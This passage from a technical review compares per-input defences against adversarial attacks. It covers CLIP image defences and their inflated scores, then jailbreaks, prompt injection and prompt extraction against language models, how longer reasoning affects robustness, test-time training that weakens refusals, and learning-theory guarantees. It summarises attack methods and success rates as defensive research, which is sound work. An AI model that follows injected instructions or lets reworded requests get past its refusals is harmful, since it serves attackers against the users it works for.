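An attacker can also exploit the order in which inputs arrive. In the tests above, the batches came in their natural order, which favours the defender. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who collects many inputs, alters them and chooses which to submit together. They report that this attacker breaks dent completely. The attacker's aim was to cause as many errors as possible, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone could make one chosen image fail.

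RMC has a related weakness, even though it handles one input at a time. It keeps the adapted model and starts from it on the next input, so an attacker could submit prepared inputs just before the target. Defences that treat each input separately and reset afterwards avoid both problems.

The other images in a batch can also distort a test in the defender's favour. The released code for the contrastive purifier compares each image with others from the same batch, all of them attacked. In that setting, the purifier seemed to withstand oblivious attacks better than its static model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* found that this advantage disappeared when the comparison images came from a separate set.

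### CLIP defences in 2025 and 2026

Many recent defences for the image-text model CLIP score very highly against attackers who don't know about them. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds weak and strong noise to each image and measures how much further the embedding moves under the strong noise. The result determines whether the defence corrects the embedding, and by how much. Averaged over 12 datasets, its accuracy was 65.4% on unaltered images and 59.8% when the attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 16 steps. The best rival defence in the same test scored 13.3% at that limit.

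Malik and colleagues state that their attacker has full access to CLIP but doesn't know that any defence exists. They also tested ReACT-CLIP with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, and its accuracy stayed near 59%. But AutoAttack was also aimed at undefended CLIP, so this result doesn't show how the defence would fare against an attacker who knows about it.

#### Scores that are too high

Some of these results can't be true robust accuracies. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 4 steps can also make any change allowed at 1 step, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise as the limit grows. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was 58.5% at 1 step and 61.0% at 4. Its true robust accuracy at 4, 8 or 16 steps therefore can't exceed 58.5%, and it could be much lower. Malik and colleagues say accuracy rises because weak attacks are harder to tell from unaltered images, so the defence leaves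 some of them uncorrected.

ATAC, Su and Balogh's method for correcting embeddings using rotated and reflected views, has a larger anomaly. Across 13 datasets, it correctly classified 80.9% of attacked images but only 60.2% of unaltered ones. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so ATAC's true robust accuracy is at most 60.2%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 86.3% and 52.7%, so ATAC misclassified at least a third of the images when they were unaltered but classified them correctly after an attack.

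A standard attack pushes the embedding away from the true class even if CLIP had already mislabelled the image. A defence that reverses the push may then lead CLIP to label the image correctly for the first time. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage and measured it in Defend-CLIP, an earlier method that also corrects embeddings. At its published settings, counting such images raised Defend-CLIP's score by 4.5 points for 4-step attacks and by 0.5 points for 16-step attacks. With a stronger correction, the score reached 85.3%, although CLIP was right on only 66.5% of unaltered images. Without an attack, the correction fixed almost none of the same mislabelled images.

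The evaluation attacks only images that CLIP initially labels correctly and retests rival defences in the same way, which removes one source of inflated scores. But the developers of a competing method ran the retests and used only oblivious attacks, so the results don't show which defence is safest against an attacker who knows the defence.

#### Tests with attacks built for the defence

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC with full knowledge of how it works. Their stronger attack deliberately triggers ATAC's correction and alters the image so that the corrected embedding is wrong. Their weaker attack tries to avoid triggering the correction. Accuracy under the weaker attack was 24.3%, because changes that raise the loss also tend to trigger the correction.

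Kim and Um tested MAC, their counterattack method, with an attack that uses BPDA to account for the whole defence. The table compares the results with those of attacks on undefended CLIP. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 intensity levels.

| Defence | Datasets | Attack on undefended CLIP | Strongest attack built for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 6 | 76.7% | 7.2% |
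| MAC | 10 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 | 61.0% | Not tested |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and attacks differ. For example, Kim and Um used 100 iterations in their main test, while Su and Balogh used 10. Kim and Um also ran the attack built for MAC against other defences. R-TPT, which tunes CLIP's prompts for each image, kept 36.2%, but an attack built for R-TPT might do much better.

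Undefended CLIP scores close to zero in these tests, so MAC and ATAC retain some protection. It is less clear whether they improve on a robust static model. Su and Balogh's comparison includes PMG-AFT, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP. On the same six datasets, its robust accuracy averages 7.6%, about the same as ATAC's 7.2% under the strongest attack. However, ATAC correctly classifies 57% of unaltered images, compared with only 34% for PMG-AFT. For CLIP, the main advantage of the per-input defence may therefore be that it reduces accuracy less on unaltered images.

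The defence-aware figures for ATAC and MAC are also upper bounds from the defences' own developers, and the earlier retests give reason for caution about such figures. AID-purifier's developers designed an attack that took the purifier into account and found it no more effective than one that ignored the purifier. Independent testers then found an attack that reduced accuracy below that of the static model.

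### Secrecy and the cost of an attack

Developers who test only against oblivious attackers, such as Malik and colleagues, argue that this is realistic. Anyone can use CLIP's public parameters to prepare an attack, but a website need not reveal what it does to an image before classifying it. The argument is reasonable for attackers who prepare images in advance, submit them once and never see the result.

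Secrecy offers less protection if the attacker can experiment. Tests with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, showed that the anti-adversary layer added nothing. An attacker may also defeat a secret defence by preparing the images differently. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.4% against the standard attack. Without using any knowledge of ATAC, an attack that stopped as soon as CLIP's label changed reduced this to 54.1%, and one that aimed for a particular wrong label reduced it to 35.4%.

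Defenders can also argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks slower. Su and Balogh point out that their attacks took 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and at most 0.15 seconds against TTC. In their timings, ATAC itself needs about 0.02 seconds to classify an image, so the attack takes roughly 35 times as long as the defence. At that rate, one machine can still attack about 130,000 images a day, so the delay would not stop many attackers.

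Slow defences take more computation to attack, but the operator has to run them on every input. Kim and Um measured 0.06 seconds per image for undefended CLIP, 0.14 seconds for MAC and 6.7 seconds for R-TPT. R-TPT was more than 100 times slower than undefended CLIP, as it was in Su and Balogh's timings.

The study of nine defences suggests that extra computation in a defence could become a strength if it forces the attacker to do even more. The attack on the score-based purifier needed about 2,000 runs of the defence per image, and each run took 176 times as long as an ordinary prediction. If an ordinary prediction takes a millisecond, the attack takes about six minutes per image, not counting the time spent calculating slopes. At that rate, one machine would need 11 years to attack a million images, but only six minutes to attack the one photograph an attacker cares about.

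## Extra computation for a single prompt in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

Developers can defend a model by training it, which gives a static defence, or by having the system do extra work on each prompt. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a method of the second type, in which a separate component assesses each request, refuses those that are clearly dangerous, and passes the rest to the model with added safety information.

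### Failure over a set of prompts and failure on one

Safety training lowers the average failure rate over many prompts, and testers usually report an average too. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks.

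Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and a harmful reply the next time. Write $p_i$ for the chance that one attempt with prompt $i$ succeeds. The average over $n$ prompts, and the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts with prompt $i$ succeeds, are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

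Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time, averaged over 100 prompts. The first fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt and never on the others. If an attacker tries each prompt 100 times, they can expect at least one success on about 63 prompts with the first model, but on one with the second.

Real models fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the success rate would have reached 86% within ten attempts. Some targets were therefore much easier to attack than average, and others much harder.

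### OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more makes attacks harder. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, and did not train them against the attacks.

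In most of the tasks, the correct behaviour was clear. For example, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that also contained malicious instructions. The attacks included prompts filled with misleading examples, an automated attacker that learned from its failures, and inputs optimised with access to the model's parameters.

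For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases it approached zero. It sometimes rose at first, probably because a model that reasons very little can't follow a complicated malicious instruction.

Longer reasoning can correct a language model's error because the prompt contains the rule the model should follow, whereas an image defence that only raises the classifier's confidence has no such information.

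Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The averages are rough, because the testers collected only 20 successful prompts per level.

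#### When the rule is ambiguous

The results for harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each request by the average quality of the worst tenth of its replies. This score is a version of CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction, calculated for each request. The score improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

An automated attacker that could reword the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Many of the requests were for information that has both harmless and harmful uses. Once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, a helpful reply might no longer break OpenAI's rules, but the automated grader still compared the reply with the original request and could count it as a failure. In a related test, the grader marked a general account of academic plagiarism as harmful, although it contained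 nothing illegal.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch between the grader and the rules. If they are right, the test provides little evidence about whether longer reasoning protects against rewording. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the rule itself.

#### Why more reasoning can fail on a particular prompt

At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases where its reasoning was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning improves robustness on average but not "pointwise", meaning for every individual case. The model may have reasoned longest on the hardest cases, so this comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures.

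Attackers can also target the model's reasoning, either by making it reason less or by distracting it into long, unproductive reasoning. The first kind of attack is easier to notice because a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.

### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI hid the models' reasoning from users, and the tests counted only the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the reasoning is visible. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the length of each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

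The table gives approximate figures for some of their results. Robustness is the share of cases in which the attack failed. Prompt extraction is an attack meant to make the model reveal confidential text from its instructions.

| What the testers checked | Model | Robustness at 100 tokens | Robustness at the longest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, final answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
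| Prompt extraction, final answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests, final answer | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection, reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Below 20% |
| Unsafe tool use during reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 87% |

The longest setting was 8,000 tokens for tool use and 16,000 for the rest.

The first three rows agree with OpenAI's findings, including the lack of improvement on harmful requests. The other two show robustness falling as reasoning gets longer, because each extra token is another opportunity for something harmful to appear. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens contain at least one is at least

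$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, even if the final answer omits it. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to act on the hidden instruction, so there may be no harm if the instruction only appears in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the steep fall for R1-Qwen-14B less worrying in practice than it looks.

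Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. A model that can use tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before it gives an answer. The evidence for this is preliminary, because Wu and colleagues only simulated tool use. Participants in a public contest also got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Reasoning works better on a robust model

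Longer reasoning was less effective against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these photographs fooled o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can follow a protective instruction only if it can still interpret the attacked input. They tested three related image-text models with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker with full access to each model altered an image to make the model produce a chosen sentence. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the image.

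A higher attacker's loss after 300 optimisation steps means the attacker is further from success. The instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the model of intermediate robustness. The attack on the least robust model succeeded despite the instruction. These figures are averages of two runs and are not success rates, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of its size.

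Image classifiers showed nearly the opposite pattern, since the nine retested per-input defences helped only weak classifiers. Reasoning may differ from these defences because it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which adversarial training helps preserve under attack.

### Results from 2026

Longer reasoning still helps some newer models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on prompts whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines separate pieces of information. For the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high.

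Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives prompt injection results with and without reasoning (which Anthropic calls "thinking"). An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with no additional safeguards in place.

| Model | Thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 |
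| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

Thinking cut successful attempts by more than half for Opus 4.8 but slightly increased them for Opus 5. The increase may be due to chance, since it amounts to about 12 extra successes in 8,000 attempts.

Changing the model mattered more than turning on thinking. With thinking on, the attacker's success rate was about 12 times lower against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic had optimised the attacker against earlier models, so one optimised against Opus 5 might do better.

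Vulnerability again varied between scenarios, which the averages don't show. With thinking on, about 45 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Anthropic also tested probes, which check incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. With or without thinking, the probes reduced the success rate against Opus 5 to 0.18% and the number of affected scenarios to four.

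Thinking gave no protection in a test of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, which visits and operates websites for a user. Citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card, VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded with thinking on and no safeguards. Safeguards reduced this to 0.5%, and turning thinking off brought it to zero.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of real situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

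Models that reason at low effort can also fail badly. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a new jailbreak on several models in *Safety Paradox*. It succeeded on 33.7% of harmful requests to GPT-5 and 93.7% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with both set to low reasoning effort.

Using high effort on every prompt is expensive. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest setting on tasks that models could solve at every setting. Starting low and increasing effort after a failed correctness check worked well for ordinary tasks. This approach is harder to use for security, because a successful attack may not trigger any check.

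### Updating the model for one prompt

Test-time training changes the model's parameters for a single request. In its simplest form, the system adjusts them so that the model predicts the words of the prompt $x$ better:

$$\theta' \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\;\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The updated model writes the reply, and the system then restores the original parameters. Developers use this method to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, such as abstract puzzles.

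Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time training can also weaken safety behaviour. They gave seven open models 50 harmful requests and generated ten replies to each. Before any update, an average of 4% of requests produced at least one harmful reply. After brief updates on the undisguised request alone, the average was 17%.

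The effect was large in some small models, but the two largest barely changed. Two models updated through a commercial service gave no harmful replies when the update used only the request. But when attackers could supply their own training material, their average success rate exceeded 90%.

The formula measures how well the model predicts the prompt and has no term for safety, so optimising it can weaken refusals. Similarly, the objective of the image defence dent does not include the true label. Restoring the parameters after the reply protects later users, but an attacker may need only that one reply.

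Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that checks whether an update has made the model more likely to produce text from a private set of harmful examples. In tests on four models, it caught every harmful update with at most 2% false alarms. They did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works, and they expect such an attacker could probably evade it.

### What carries over from image classifiers

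Average and individual risk can differ in language models as well as in image classifiers, and both kinds of model need testing against attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. This happened with many image defences, which were tested with attacks designed for an undefended classifier.

The mathematics of robust loss is harder to apply to prompts than to images. For an image, testers can change each pixel by at most 8 steps and assume that the true label stays the same. Prompts have no agreed equivalent. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. As Zaremba and colleagues point out, adversarial training requires developers to know which changes an attacker may make, and nobody can list them all for language.

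Without such a set, robust accuracy for prompts has no precise definition and cannot be certified. A narrow task can supply one. In OpenAI's maths tests, the attacker could write anything inside the marked passage except the closing marker, and the correct answer never changed. But there are far too many possible passages to test, so the results show only how the model handled the attacks tried.

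Harm also has no single correct label, unlike a photograph of a cat. Whether a reply is harmful depends on the developer's rules, the level of detail and the user's purpose. Automated judges also make errors. Antonelli and colleagues checked one against 300 replies that people had already labelled, and its labels differed from theirs on 27. It also classified every one of 50 meaningless or incomplete replies as harmful.

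Unlike adversarial training and many image defences, longer reasoning generally improves a model's answers even when nobody is attacking it.

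## When a defence aimed at one input helps

A per-input defence may run hundreds of optimisation steps before it answers, but its output is still one label for one input. Suppose that the training data $D$ are fixed, and that the procedure $A$ makes no random choices and treats each observed input $x'$ separately. The same input then always gets the same label, so the whole defence is a function:

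$$g(x')=A(D,x').$$

This function is itself a classifier. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses the same construction to turn a test-time procedure into an ordinary predictor with the same average worst-case error. An attacker who knows $A$ and $D$ therefore faces a static model, and succeeds if some allowed change $\delta$ makes $g(x+\delta)$ differ from the true label $y$.

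Moving after the attacker helps a defender only if the defender learns something by waiting. Wang, Ju and colleagues argued that their test-time defence, dent, has an advantage because it moves last. But the defender learns only $x'$, which the attacker chose knowing what answer every possible input would produce. With unlimited storage, a developer could write all those answers in a table before any attack, and the table would be exactly as robust as the defence.

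Per-input defences can still help, because $g$ may be a better classifier than the static model it starts from. If it is not, any gain must come from breaking at least one of these conditions. The attacker may not know the defence, or the defender may know the true label. The defence may also make random choices, change between queries, decline to answer or use other test inputs.

### A richer function

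Developers usually train a classifier from some limited family. A procedure that fits a new member of the family to each input can produce a combined function outside that family. For example, if three points on a line have labels A, B and A in that order, no single threshold can protect all three, but a separate threshold fitted near each observed input can protect that input.

Montasser and colleagues describe an earlier, stronger result. For some families of classifiers with a small VC dimension, a learner can reach low robust error, but only if it may choose a final classifier from outside the family.

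This kind of gain doesn't depend on secrecy, so it remains even when the attacker knows about the defence. It doesn't depend on waiting for the input either, so a developer might get the same gain by training a richer static model. That may explain why the score-based purifier helped an ordinary classifier but still did worse than adversarially trained ones. No function of one input can help when the attacker can turn two inputs with different labels into the same observed input.

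### What the attacker or the defender knows

Keeping the defence secret does not remove the weak points of $g$, so secrecy protects only until the attacker learns about the defence or finds a weak point by experiment.

Knowing the label in advance gives more lasting protection. Storing an important image with its correct label adds information that the original training data lacked, so an attacker can fail even when they know the whole defence. But an operator can't do this for a scan or message that has just arrived.

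### Random choices made after the attack

Random choices help if the defence makes them after the attacker has committed to an input. Chen and colleagues call this private randomness. Write $g_\omega$ for the classifier that results from a random draw $\omega$. An attacker who must act before the draw can do no better than one who sees it first:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{P}_\omega\big(g_\omega(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}_\omega\big(\text{some }\delta\in\mathcal{S}\text{ gives }g_\omega(x+\delta)\neq y\big).$$

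Suppose a defence picks one of ten networks at random for each query. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no single change to the input fools more than six. An attacker who knows which network will answer always succeeds, but without that knowledge the attacker succeeds at most 60% of the time. If one change fools all ten networks, the random choice doesn't help.

Retrying weakens the protection. If the defence makes a fresh random draw each time, an attacker with a 60% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Randomness therefore suits cases in which a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, such as an attempt to enter a guarded building.

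The random choices must also stay secret. Some defences keep an adapted model from one query to the next, and Chen and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the attacker can see this stored state. If the defence is deterministic, an attacker who knows all its past inputs can work out the state anyway. If it uses private randomness, they can't do this unless the randomness leaks. Chen and colleagues tested only defences whose state stayed secret, so the gain they measured from retraining a network on every batch depends on that secrecy.

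### Models that change between queries

Goodfellow's toy example of a changing model is a classifier that stores every input it receives and gives no answer when one is repeated.

An attacker who submits 10,000 images to a fixed classifier with a 2% error rate can cause errors on nearly all of them by finding one mistake and repeating it. If the same classifier has a memory, repeated images cause no errors, so the attacker has to keep submitting new ones and causes only about 200 errors. No fixed model with the same ordinary error rate can match this.

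If the system must always answer, it can give repeated inputs a random label. With ten possible labels, an attacker who wants a particular wrong one then gets it on only 10% of repeats.

Goodfellow considers this defence impractical and lists several weaknesses:

- Honest users also repeat inputs. Two people who receive the same email may both ask whether it is spam, and the second would get no answer.
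- An attacker can add a little noise to each copy. The defender can respond by rejecting near matches, but this turns away more honest users.
- An attacker with a private copy of the model can collect mistakes in advance. At an error rate of 2%, about 500,000 private tries would yield 10,000 different mistakes, enough to make every live query an error.

He hopes that later defences will change unpredictably enough for a stolen copy to go out of date quickly. Such a model can't change freely, because it is accurate only if its decision boundary stays close to the true one. He therefore expects developers will also need to let it decline inputs near the boundary, ask people for the true labels of suspicious inputs, and limit the number of queries. If finding a mistake takes 50 queries on average, a limit of ten a day would stretch the search to about five days, although an attacker with five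 accounts could finish in one.

Goodfellow also suspects that these measures work only in combination, so adding one may bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. He ran no experiments, so this is a research proposal. The toy example proves only that a changing model can beat fixed ones against one simple attack.

The memory also does not protect the first person affected. It limits how often an attacker can reuse a mistake, but an attacker who wants a single error does not need to reuse it.

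### Declining to answer

A system that can decline to label an input doesn't have to recognise every altered one, because researchers usually count declining an altered input as a success. They usually count an error if the system declines an unaltered input or mislabels any input, altered or not.

A classifier that can decline to classify an input can withstand attacks of roughly twice the radius. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds on Florian Tramèr's proof that classifiers with and without this option are equivalent, up to this difference in radius.

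1. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to everything within a distance $\varepsilon/2$ of an original input. A new system accepts an observed input only if the classifier gives one label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.
2. If an attacker moves the original by up to $\varepsilon$, the midpoint of that move lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both the original and the observed input. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the new system either returns the same correct label or declines.
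3. The reverse also works. Suppose a system that can decline makes no errors on an input at radius $\varepsilon$. When an attacker moves the input by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the defender searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the observed input for any point that the system accepts, and returns its label.
4. The search always finds a point, because the original is in range and the system accepts it. Every point in range is also within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so any label found is correct.

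In the earlier example, points at 0 and 1 have different labels and an attacker can move each by up to 0.6, so every classifier fails on at least one. A system with a threshold at 0.5 that declines everything between 0.2 and 0.8 makes no errors, because neither point can move far enough to get the wrong label. It also accepts both points when they are unaltered.

The third step gives a way to check claims about systems that can decline to answer. If such a system withstands changes of 8 steps per pixel, there must also be a classifier that always answers and is equally robust to changes of 4 steps. The search may take far too long to run, so the claim could be true even if nobody has trained such a classifier. But if the implied classifier would be far better than any known one, the original tests were probably too weak. Palumbo and colleagues report that Tramèr used this argument to question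 several published defences.

Declining an input shifts the burden of handling it elsewhere. A hospital can send a declined scan to a doctor, but an attacker who only wants to delay the diagnosis has then succeeded. A spam filter can treat declined messages as spam, which does little harm if few of them are legitimate.

### Guarantees against arbitrary inputs

The equivalence assumes that the attacker can make only limited changes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker replace test inputs with anything. They cite spammers who get explicit images past filters by making obvious changes, such as adding a large coloured rectangle.

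Against such an attacker, a useful system must be able to decline to label some inputs, because nobody can predict the labels of inputs unlike anything in the training data. It must also receive the test inputs, without their labels, before it selects which to decline.

Suppose inputs lie on a line and the true rule is "positive" inside one unknown interval and "negative" outside it. If every training example is negative, the interval must fit inside a gap between neighbouring examples, but it could be any gap. A system that chose what to decline before receiving the test inputs would have to decline every gap, which is nearly the whole line. A system that first receives 10,000 test inputs can decline those in gaps containing more than 100 of them and label the rest negative. Since the interval lies in a single gap, this system makes at most 100 errors.

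#### The Rejectron algorithm

In the general method, called Rejectron, the learner first trains a classifier $h$. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the whole procedure, then replaces any number of test inputs. The learner decides which test inputs to decline only after this replacement.

1. The learner searches the family for a classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
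2. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the learner declines every input on which they disagree and returns to the first step.
3. Otherwise it stops and uses $h$ to label the inputs that remain.

The method assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the search would find a large disagreement and continue. The learner declines few unaltered test inputs, because they come from the same distribution as the training examples, which it never declines.

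With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs, VC dimension $d$ and failure probability $\delta$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of errors and the share of unaltered inputs declined are each at most

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For a VC dimension of 10, a 1% failure probability and 10,000 examples, this is about 17%. In a batch of 10,000, the system could make up to 1,700 errors and decline up to 1,700 unaltered inputs. Cutting both limits to 1.5% would take about two million training examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families and distributions, no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

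#### Who bears the cost

Rejectron can stop an attacker who fills most of a batch with copies of one mistake, because those copies produce a large disagreement. With $\epsilon$ at 17%, however, up to 1,700 copies in a batch of 10,000 may get through. A single altered input makes up 0.01% of the batch, far too little to force the search to continue, so the guarantee gives almost no protection to one chosen input.

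The method may also decline some honest users' inputs more often than others'. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it when the training data represent some people poorly, as with commercial systems that inferred gender from faces and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned people. They recommend collecting more varied data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all.

Waiting for a batch is acceptable in some services. For example, a platform could run its image filter again each night and remove any images it had missed. Chen and colleagues tested the related method URejectron and found that deep networks are a harder problem than the theory suggests.

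### Test inputs that arrive together

Montasser and colleagues return to limited changes and show that a batch can help even if the system must answer every time. Their learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, each of which the attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon$. It then picks any classifier in the family that meets two conditions:

- It gives the correct label to each training example and to everything within $\varepsilon$ of it.
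- It gives each observed test input the same label as everything within $\varepsilon$ of that input, whatever the label is.

The method depends on the second condition. The original of each test input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, so the classifier gives both the same label even though the learner never sees the original. The classifier therefore makes the same errors on the altered inputs as on the originals. The originals are random draws, so the usual theory of learning without an attacker applies to them.

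The resulting bound on the share of errors, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a VC dimension of 10, 10,000 examples and a 1% failure probability, this is $(142.9+6.6)/10{,}000$, or about 1.5%.

1. Training and test originals together make 20,000 random examples, so we can imagine drawing them all first and then splitting them at random into two halves.
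2. Take one way of labelling all 20,000 that contains 150 mistakes. It fits the training half perfectly only if every mistake falls in the test half, and the chance of that is at most $2^{-150}$.
3. A family with VC dimension 10 can label the 20,000 examples in at most about $20{,}000^{10}$ ways, which is roughly $2^{143}$.
4. The chance that any labelling with 150 or more mistakes gets through is therefore at most about $2^{-7}$, which is below 1%.

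The best earlier bound for learners that handle one input at a time grows with $2^d$ instead of $d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. When $d$ is 10, the factor is 1,024 instead of 10. Montasser and colleagues also show that their guarantee holds if the attacker alters the training inputs within the same limit, provided the labels stay correct.

#### The price of twice the radius

The 1.5% bound holds only if some classifier in the family correctly classifies every input within $2\varepsilon$ of each original. The distance is $2\varepsilon$ because the attacker can move an input by $\varepsilon$ and the second condition covers another $\varepsilon$ beyond that. For the usual image attack of 8 steps per pixel, the family must contain a classifier that makes no errors within 16 steps per pixel of each original.

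Suppose that inputs at 0 and 1 have different labels and the attacker can move each by up to 0.3. A static classifier with a threshold at 0.5 is perfectly robust. But if the attacker moves the inputs to 0.3 and 0.7, the second condition requires the classifier to give every point from 0 to 0.6 the same label, and every point from 0.4 to 1 the same label. These ranges overlap, so no classifier that tells the two inputs apart can meet the condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this problem, even though a static classifier solves it.

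If no classifier is perfect at twice the radius, the learner picks the one that comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its error is at most twice the error of the best classifier at $2\varepsilon$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the best classifier fails on 10% of inputs at 16 steps, the upper bound on the learner's error at 8 steps is at least 20%, however much data the developer collects. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the leaderboard results mislabels about 25% of images at 8 steps, so the guarantee is probably weak for photographs unless much better classifiers exist.

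For deep networks, Montasser and colleagues suggest applying adversarial training to the labelled examples and the observed test inputs together. The network would learn to give each test input a label that doesn't change when the input is slightly altered. They did not test this, and their theorem doesn't prove that it works when the network is too large for their bound to be useful.

#### Why the guarantee doesn't cover one input

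The 1.5% is an average over the batch. It allows about 150 errors among 10,000 inputs, and neither the operator nor the users can choose where those errors fall. Write $e_i(\tilde z)$ for the error on input $i$, either 0 or 1, when the attacker submits the altered batch $\tilde z$. Then

$$\max_{\tilde z}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(\tilde z)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\tilde z}e_i(\tilde z).$$

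The theorem limits the left side, where the attacker must do as much damage as possible with one altered batch. On the right side, the attacker can prepare a different batch for each target, as in input-targeted poisoning. The right side could therefore be 100% even if no batch produces more than 150 errors.

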